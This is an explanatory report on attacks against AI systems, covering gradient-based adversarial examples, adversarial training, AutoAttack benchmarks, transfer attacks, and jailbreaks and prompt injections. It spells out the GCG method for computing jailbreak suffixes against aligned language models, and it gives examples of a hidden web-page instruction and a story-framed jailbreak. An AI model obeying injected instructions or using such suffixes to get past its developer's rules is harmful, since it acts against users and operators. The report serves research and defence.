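# Advanced attacks on AI systems: techniques, case studies and the defences that failed

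## Background: attackers, targets and kinds of evidence

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something that its developer, operator or user does not want. The target may be a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes (this photograph shows a cat, this file is malicious), or a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text and can also operate other software. Both are usually neural networks, which are long calculations that depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule by which such a network tells a cat from a dog, so it can't be read and checked for flaws. Attackers instead find flaws by calculation or by trial and error.

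The simplest attack is one calculated change to one picture. Advanced attacks build on the same idea. Some take hundreds of small calculations, some are developed on one model and then used against another, some are refined using the target's answers, and some extend over a whole conversation or several parts of a product.

### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x that a network classified correctly, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. An optimisation program found approximate solutions for every image they tried, on several networks, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.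 In one published set, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

The direction of a change to an image affects a network's accuracy far more than the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while calculated changes roughly sixteen times weaker reduced accuracy to zero.

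Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then replaced the slow search with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

x is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered image. L is the loss, which training tries to reduce. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one number per pixel, for how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Every pixel that affects the loss therefore changes by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack uses the same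 kind of gradient as training, but changes the image instead of the network's parameters.

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their explanation of why such tiny changes matter with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute size of the weights. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01 (values chosen only for illustration), the total rises by 0.07 with 1,000 inputs and by 10.5 with 150,000, about the number in a small colour photograph, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases. Random noise does not have this effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

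Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, come close because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They count the success of their attack, which needs little computation, as evidence for this. It is decent evidence that the networks are roughly linear over a distance of ε, but rather weaker evidence that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

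On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a stronger type, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a related network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong at ε = 0.1.

The near-total failure in these figures comes from the digit experiments, where the allowed change was a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink. People can see a change that large, although they can still read the digits. The same paper's famous demonstration of an invisible change was a separate experiment on one picture. It altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with a change of ε = 0.007, equal to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

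Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence, adversarial training, which trains the network on both altered and clean images. The maxout network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same attack as the training.

### What attackers know and what they want

Computing ∇L requires the model's parameters, so the one-step attack makes a strong assumption about the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the parameters, can observe the model's internal state and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and the other two levels differ in what those outputs contain. Some services return scores ("dog, 0.83; wolf, 0.12"), which the attacker can use to check whether the last change helped a little. Others return only the final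 answer ("dog"), so most small changes have no visible effect.

MITRE, an American organisation that runs federally funded research centres, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. According to *ATLAS* (2026), attacks optimised with full access to the model are the most effective, while black-box attacks need more queries and may have to pass through a service that the victim is monitoring. An attacker can avoid both problems by developing the attack on a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker controls, and then using it on the target. Scores can also leak, because some systems write them to logs or include them in responses although no user needs them.

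An attacker's computing power is separate from their access. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. This convention comes from cryptography. It is useful for judging whether a defence is secure, but poor for predicting what a fraudster with little time will attempt.

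An attacker may want a wrong output, such as a face-recognition system accepting the wrong face. With a language model, the attacker may want content that the developer has forbidden, or a harmful action if the model can send messages or move files. Other attackers want data, such as a user's private conversation or a password. Some want the model itself, and get it either by taking the file or by model extraction, which means rebuilding a model, or its abilities, from its answers. The thief can then use the copy without paying the owner's fees, and also gains white-box access for the next attack.

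The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be counted by attempts or by targets. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 targets and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by targets. A reader who does not know which one a paper reports can be off by a factor of ten.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two attacks on language models get mixed up constantly. They differ in who is attacking whom.

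A jailbreak is an input with which a user, the attacker, gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, a developer might tell a cookery assistant to discuss only food. A user who wants film reviews could then ask for a short story in which two chefs argue about the latest releases. If the assistant writes the story and includes the reviews, it has broken the developer's rule.

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing turnips. The page's owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that processes the page to finish with a poem, and the assistant ends its summary with one. The user has done nothing wrong but is the one harmed, though only slightly in this case.

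Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence in that material as an instruction. An injected instruction to "forward the last ten e-mails" could do more harm than the poem. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction between the two attacks. They write that jailbreaks mostly aim to produce content that could harm the public, while injections mostly aim to harm particular users by leaking data, deleting files or sending messages that nobody authorised.

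MITRE's catalogue uses both terms more broadly. Its entry for prompt injection includes a "direct" variety, in which the user types the hostile instructions, and this overlaps heavily with jailbreaking. Its jailbreak entry also covers altering a model's parameters to remove the refusals. From here on, both terms have the narrower meanings given above.

### Three meanings of "multi-step"

Writers call quite different attacks "multi-step", and the defences that might stop them have little in common.

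Each step of an iterative attack is a calculation. The attacker makes a small change like the one in the formula, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues mention GCG, a method that searches for a string of text to add to a prompt. It takes 500 steps, with 512 trials of the model at each, or 256,000 trials in all, to produce a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the attacker does this on a private copy of the model, the victim receives only the finished input and can't detect the earlier steps.

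The steps of a multi-turn attack are messages in a conversation with a language model. MITRE describes a typical pattern in which the user starts with harmless requests, builds trust and then gradually crosses the developer's limits. The attacker needs no mathematics, and an operator that keeps logs has a record of the whole attack.

An attack chain is a sequence of different stages, each of which makes the next possible. ATLAS lays out its case studies this way. In one case, researchers found private container registries (online stores of packaged software) that their owners had left open to the internet. They downloaded more than 20,000 packages without a password and found 1,453 different AI models inside, with full access to the parameters. An attacker could then alter a model and, because many of the registries also accepted uploads, put it back under its old name, so that the victim's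 own systems would install it. The early stages involve only ordinary computer security, with no machine learning, but they give an outsider white-box access to the models.

The three can combine. A chain may well have an iterative attack or a long conversation as one of its stages.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments give the most exact numbers. Researchers choose the model, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, and can vary one while holding the others fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues did this when they compared networks with and without adversarial training. These experiments are less realistic, however, because the model may be small, the attacker may have the parameters, and no security team is watching the queries. A 99.9% error rate on handwritten digits applies only to the digits and classifier tested.

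Researchers re-test published defences to find out whether they still work once the attacker knows about them. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. A working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a re-test that finds no attack doesn't confirm the claim, because the attacker may have been weak. The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and the procedures differ.

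When researchers attack a commercial product, they face the filters and limits the company has installed, which no laboratory copy fully reproduces. A successful attack proves that the product was vulnerable that day. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because researchers choose their targets and have little reason to write up failed attempts. The damage is also often hypothetical. In the registry case, the researchers downloaded the models, but ATLAS describes the tampering as something an adversary could do next.

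Only records of real attacks show whether people with bad intentions bother to attack AI systems. These records are patchy because a victim has to notice the attack and then be willing to report it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that MITRE launched to encourage victims to come forward, in which trusted contributors share anonymised reports. Loss figures need particular care. In the case MITRE calls ShadowRay, unknown attackers took over computers running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. MITRE's case file gives the estimated value of the compromised machines as nearly $1 billion. Colter and colleagues, also writing for MITRE, give almost $1 billion as the cost to users of the hijacked machines and computing time, which is a different quantity and sounds much more like an actual loss.

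Surveys of practitioners can uncover attacks that never became public. They are also good evidence of what companies fear and have prepared for. But they are only indirect evidence about attackers, because respondents can report only what their company detected and may call any odd chatbot behaviour "prompt injection".

### ATLAS's labels and grades

This report often refers to ATLAS, which MITRE (2023) describes as a knowledge base built on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups. It had 33 case studies in September 2025 and has grown since. ATLAS labels each case as either an exercise, which is an attack staged by researchers, or an incident, which is an event outside research. The labels follow the division Colter and colleagues make in the phrase "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises" (red teaming means attacking a system to test it).

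MITRE labels a case an exercise or an incident according to who attacked and why, not whether the target was real. MathGPT was a public website that used a language model to solve mathematics problems. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp got it to run code of his choosing, obtained the site's secret key for the language model and caused a denial of service. He then reported the flaws to the people responsible. MITRE labels the case an exercise, though it uses the words "in this incident" in its description. An attack can also be labelled an incident without fooling a model. One example is a malicious software package from December 2022 that had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, and stole information from the computers it was installed on.

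Techniques, as opposed to cases, carry a maturity grade. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three of them, defined by the evidence for the technique's use:

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system |

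*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the grades as a filter that helps defenders separate emerging threats from mature ones. As the definition is worded, a single incident is enough for the top grade, so the grades don't measure frequency.

MITRE's grade for a general technique can mislead readers because some varieties of the technique may have a lower grade. In the July 2026 data, MITRE grades crafting adversarial inputs as realized, but only one of its five varieties, manual modification, has that grade. In manual modification, a person alters the input by hand and sees what gets through. White-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer from a surrogate model, the methods most common in the research literature, are graded only as demonstrated. Prompt injection as a whole is graded as realized, and so is its "direct"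 variety, where the user is the attacker. Injection through material that the model reads, the narrower sense in which this report uses the term, is graded only as demonstrated.

A low grade does not prove safety either. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes (synthetic voices or video of real people) as merely feasible, but the same entry cites a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because the definitions require an attack on an AI-enabled system, and the fraudsters deceived people. Or the entry, which dates from April 2026, may need correcting.

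## Experiments on attacks computed in many small steps

The one-step attack computes the gradient at the original image and follows it for the whole distance ε. This works well when the loss rises in a nearly straight line, but when the loss curves, that gradient is a poor guide to how the loss changes further away. An iterative attack corrects for this by recomputing the gradient after every small step, so the attacker can change direction along the way.

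### Projected gradient descent

The standard iterative attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L))

The part in brackets is the one-step attack with a smaller step size, α, in place of ε. Π is the projection, which keeps the image within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

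1. The attacker adds random noise to the original image, within the budget, to get a starting point.
2. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, the projection moves it back to the edge of the budget. With ε = 0.1, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.61 goes back to 0.60.
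4. The attacker repeats the second and third stages a fixed number of times, then restarts from new random noise and keeps the best result.

On MNIST digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Those steps add up to 0.4, so without the projection, a pixel that kept moving in one direction could change by more than ε.

A one-pixel image shows why small steps help. Let δ be the change to the pixel, let ε be 0.1, and suppose the loss is 1 − 100(δ − 0.03)². With no change the loss is 0.91, and it rises as δ increases from zero. The one-step attack therefore moves the pixel up by the full 0.1, far past the peak, and the loss drops to 0.51, which is worse for the attacker than no change. Three steps of 0.01 raise the loss to 0.96, then 0.99, then 1, where the gradient is zero and the attack stops.

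The step size still matters. With steps of 0.05, the attacker jumps from 0 to 0.05, finds that the loss now falls in that direction, jumps back to 0, and repeats this forever. The loss never gets above 0.96.

Attackers use restarts because a real loss has many peaks, and they may miss a higher one if they only climb the nearest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images. For each image, the peaks were far apart but about equally high. They therefore conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

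### Searching for the smallest change

A PGD attacker fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had approached the problem from the other end. Their attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces it, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The function f compares the network's scores for the different labels before they are turned into probabilities. In the version they preferred, f is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the wrong label the attacker wants. It is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when the attack succeeds.

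The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails, while a c that is too large makes it succeed with a bigger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps per value, or 200,000 steps in all. No attack in the paper took more than a few minutes per image.

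Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for three measures of size: the number of altered pixels, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and the largest change to any one pixel. ε limits the last of these, so the attack built for that measure can be compared directly with the simpler attacks. On MNIST, with a wrong label chosen at random, the one-step attack produced that label for 42% of the images, however large a change they allowed. An iterative version succeeded on all the images with an average change of 0.19, and Carlini and Wagner's own attack did so with 0.16. On photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the three attacks had success rates of 2%, 99% and 100% respectively.

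When the attacker would accept any wrong label, however, all three attacks succeeded on all the ImageNet photographs, with the same average change of 0.004. So on an undefended network, one step is often enough to cause a mistake. The extra steps mainly help an attacker who wants a particular mistake or faces a defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks largely by making the gradient vanish.

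### Adversarial training with PGD

The adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014 used one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues put PGD in their place and stated the goal as one problem with an attacker inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and the average runs over the training images. The part in square brackets is the attack, in which δ may be any change within the budget. The minimisation outside it is ordinary training.

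In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. This changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs a new attack. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, so each training update took about eight gradient calculations instead of the usual one.

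With ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory". Their training also reduced accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the same type of network after normal training.

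When the budget was large, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of altered images those attacks produce, but had no resistance to PGD. This casts doubt on the improvement Goodfellow and colleagues reported on MNIST, which they measured only with the one-step attack.

The size of the network also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. Their explanation is that a robust network has to classify the whole neighbourhood of each image correctly, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the images alone.

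### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

An accuracy of 45.8% under PGD is an upper limit on the network's real robustness, since a better attack might lower it. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD often greatly overestimates robustness, and they traced this to the fixed step size and the usual loss function.

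The replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a very large step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. In the one-pixel example, an attacker stuck between 0 and 0.05 would go back to 0.05, halve the step and reach 0.025, where the loss is 0.9975.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is a problem because it depends on the network's confidence. If a network gives three labels the scores 10, 8 and 5, the first has a probability of about 88%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which label the network picks for any image, so the network is no harder to fool. But the probability of the first label is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative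 loss takes the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. For a correctly classified image with these scores, the ratio is 2/5 before the multiplication and 200/500 after it, so multiplying the scores doesn't change the loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, as Carlini and Wagner did. Square Attack is a black-box method that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

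The table gives the accuracy that four CIFAR-10 classifiers kept under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last classifier uses adversarial training, and the first three use other published defences.

| Defence | Clean images | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
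| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The first network looks almost immune if it is tested only with the usual loss. On the second, FAB failed on every image, and the black-box attack succeeded on more images than any of the white-box ones. The third is close to defenceless, although it looks fairly robust when tested with Square Attack alone. In every row, the combined figure is lower than the best single attack's figure because the attacks succeed on different images.

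Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers whose answers involve no randomness. In 48 cases the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, and the most robust networks in the comparison used variations on the same training. PGD therefore seems to work well for adversarial training but to be unreliable for testing someone else's defence.

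AutoAttack isn't a conclusive test either. It computes new inputs for each network but always uses the same procedure, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper that describes it, *RobustBench*, also invites attacks designed for particular defences, so that researchers don't simply tailor their networks to AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026.

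The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. A normally trained network in the ranking classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under attack. By late 2020 the best entry had reached 65.87% under attack and 91.10% on clean images. In an older copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top network scores 71.07% under attack and 93.27% on clean images. A network by Wang and colleagues is second, with 70.69% and 93.25%.

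The record is now at least 71.07% and probably somewhat higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a newer, larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the one by Wang and colleagues has dropped to fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026) still calls the 70.69% network state of the art, which is out of date.

Going from zero to 71% is real progress, but it would not be enough for a bank. By changing each pixel by about 3%, an attacker can still make the 71.07% network misclassify nearly a quarter of the images it otherwise gets right. Training that network also took 50 million additional synthetic images. CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy test, with only ten classes. The one ImageNet classifier that Croce and Hein tested against this type of change fell from 63.4% to 27.6% accuracy when the allowed pixel changes were half as large, although that result dates from 2020.

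The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk, from eight points in the work of Mądry and colleagues to a point or two at the top of the leaderboard. That comparison slightly favours the robust networks, because they use so much extra training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats some loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off. Progress seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on the leaderboard at this budget, none more recent than 2024.

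*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that developers almost never use the best defences in practice, because these defences need too much computation, reduce normal performance and usually stop only a narrowly defined type of attack.

### Why text is harder

All the attacks so far depend on changing an input slightly, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. A language model's input, however, is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate tokens between "turnip" and "carrot", so an attacker has to either replace a whole token or leave it unchanged.

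The attacker can still compute a gradient. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if the input moved a tiny distance from one token's numbers towards another's. But a tiny move doesn't correspond to any text, so the attacker has to replace the whole token, which is a much larger change. As with the one-step attack in the one-pixel example, the gradient may be misleading over that distance.

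Zou and colleagues developed a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically of 20 tokens. GCG then improves the suffix, using the gradient only to shortlist candidate changes and testing those candidates on the model.

The attacker first needs a loss to minimise. Zou and colleagues use one that is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. They reason that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. Requiring one exact harmful answer would be unnecessarily strict, since many answers would satisfy the attacker. The target includes the restated request because a suffix could produce a single word of agreement just by changing the subject to something harmless.

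Each step of GCG then has three parts:

1. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, the attacker uses the gradient to pick the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising. This gives 5,120 possible replacements.
2. The attacker chooses 512 of these at random, puts each one into the suffix by itself and runs the model to measure the actual loss.
3. The attacker keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and starts the next step from the new suffix.

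Without the shortlist, the attack would have to test every possible single-token replacement at every step. For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 (a number chosen for illustration), that would be 600,000 replacements per step. With the shortlist, a standard run of 500 steps takes the 256,000 trials mentioned earlier, plus the gradient calculations. At one trial per second, this would still take almost three days. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues needed only 20 gradient calculations per attempt for their hardest attack on a CIFAR-10 image.

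Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the hardest test, the attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string. It succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded for 25% and 3% with the same number of trials. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in the suffix beforehand and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the strings.

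They also looked for a universal suffix, one that works for many different requests. They added up the losses for 25 harmful requests, bringing in each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The resulting suffixes succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2, where success meant that the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. An attacker with such a suffix can reuse it without repeating the long calculation.

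### Gradient attacks on language models since 2025

GCG showed that computed attacks on chatbots were possible, but such attacks have not taken over from human attackers as PGD did for images, where a short program can break a defence far better than any person could. Skilled people still regularly find jailbreaks for language models where the programs fail. A 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues describes existing automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and dependent on a lot of tuning. It calls the current gradient-based ones "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work directly on text, such as having a second language model suggest and revise prompts.

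Gradient attacks can still work well against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used one against RPO, a defence that adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. Their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attack based on reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its failed attempts how to write better attacks, reached 98%. But the same kinds of attacks worked on models with and without RPO or similar prompt-based defences, so the 96% is better evidence that RPO is weak than that gradient attacks have become reliable.

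There is also little sign of such attacks outside research, which is consistent with MITRE grading white-box optimisation as "demonstrated". One obstacle is that the attacks need the model's parameters, which the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots keep secret. This obstacle can sometimes be overcome, since some of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed on open models also worked on commercial ones.

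## Theory and experiments on attacks that transfer between models

An attack computed on an open model can work on a commercial one because adversarial examples often transfer: an input that fools one model tends to fool others that do the same task. An attack through a surrogate has three stages:

1. The attacker downloads a model similar to the target, or trains one.
2. The attacker computes an adversarial example on this surrogate with a white-box method, such as the one-step attack or PGD.
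3. The attacker sends the finished input to the target.

Researchers have used versions of this procedure against a commercial e-mail filter and online translators, but the early experiments had simpler targets.

### From malware detectors to hosted models

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing an object can corrupt the file. An attacker who knew everything about a linear detector almost always got a malicious file past it by adding five to ten keywords.

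A second attacker had no access to the detector's parameters or training data and had only 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on. This attacker had the detector label the files, trained a surrogate on the labels and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the detector only slightly less often than the first attacker's. The second attacker did know which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, which a real attacker may not know.

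Szegedy and colleagues tested whether an attack still transfers when the two models have no training data in common. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and trained a third network on the other. They then altered digits so that the first network always got them wrong, with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these digits and the third 5.9%, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3%. The smallest changes that fooled the first network therefore transferred weakly, but somewhat larger ones transferred much better.

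In both experiments, the attacker had data from the same source as the target's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed most of this requirement. Their attacker begins with about 100 images and can only ask the target for labels. Labelling random noise didn't help, because surrogates trained on it failed to learn the task. The attacker instead builds up a collection of useful images:

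1. The attacker asks the target to label every image in the collection and trains a surrogate on the answers.
2. For each image, the attacker computes how the surrogate's score for the target's label depends on each pixel.
3. The attacker moves every pixel by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of that dependence, and adds the result to the collection as a new image.
4. The attacker repeats the process with the larger collection.

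The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. The collection doubles every round, from 100 images to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on data its users uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got a network with 94.97% accuracy, but could not see its parameters. They started one surrogate from 150 other MNIST digits, and after six rounds it classified 81.20% of test digits correctly. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using this surrogate. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate. MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered using it, so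 a surrogate can evidently be rather bad at the task and still be useful for an attack.

Papernot and colleagues then attacked models trained on the services of Amazon and Google. As surrogates, they used a neural network and logistic regression, a simpler model that converts weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities. The table shows the share of altered digits that the targets misclassified, again with ε = 0.3. In the row for 2,000 queries, the attacker regularly reversed the direction of the pixel changes and, after the third round, added only 400 randomly chosen new images per round.

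| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because Papernot and colleagues had trained the target models themselves, through their own accounts, on a public set of digits, and because people can see a change of ε = 0.3. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes this Google service, which users supplied with their own data, from Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its data. The experiments are good evidence that keeping a model's parameters secret does not protect it, but we can learn little from them about how hard it would have been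 to fool a finished commercial product.

The surrogate doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested five types on MNIST. A decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the digits they had altered to fool logistic regression. A neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. Letting all five models vote was a weak defence, since the majority still misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

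### How similar gradients make an attack transfer

An image with three pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the gradient of the target's loss is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). An attacker who knows this moves the pixels up, down and up by ε, and the loss rises by

(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)ε = 1.0ε

Another attacker has only a surrogate, whose gradient is (0.4, −0.1, −0.2). This attacker moves the pixels up, down and down. On the target, the first two changes help and the third hurts:

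(0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2)ε = 0.6ε

At the same ε, the transfer attack raises the target's loss by 60% as much as the white-box attack does. If the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 0.03, the white-box attacker needs ε = 0.03 and the transfer attacker needs ε = 0.05. Larger changes to the input can therefore make up for an imperfect surrogate, as they did for Szegedy and colleagues.

If the limit is instead on the straight-line distance between the images, and the attacker moves along the gradient itself, the proportion is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is about 0.67 here. It would be 1 if the gradients pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles. Two random directions in an image with thousands of pixels are almost at right angles, so an unrelated surrogate would be nearly useless.

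Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used a linear approximation of this kind to identify three influences on transfer. Two of these are how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's and how large the target's gradient is. If every number in the target's gradient were twice as large, both attackers in the example would gain twice as much, so even a poor surrogate can be enough against a very sensitive target.

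The last influence is how much the surrogate's loss varies. A complicated surrogate can have peaks in its loss that are accidents of its training data. An attacker who climbs one of these peaks may fail even against the same type of model trained on different data. Simpler models have smoother losses, so they usually make better surrogates. For the same reason, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), an attacker who has the target's parameters may still do better by computing the attack on a smoother surrogate. Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep neural networks.

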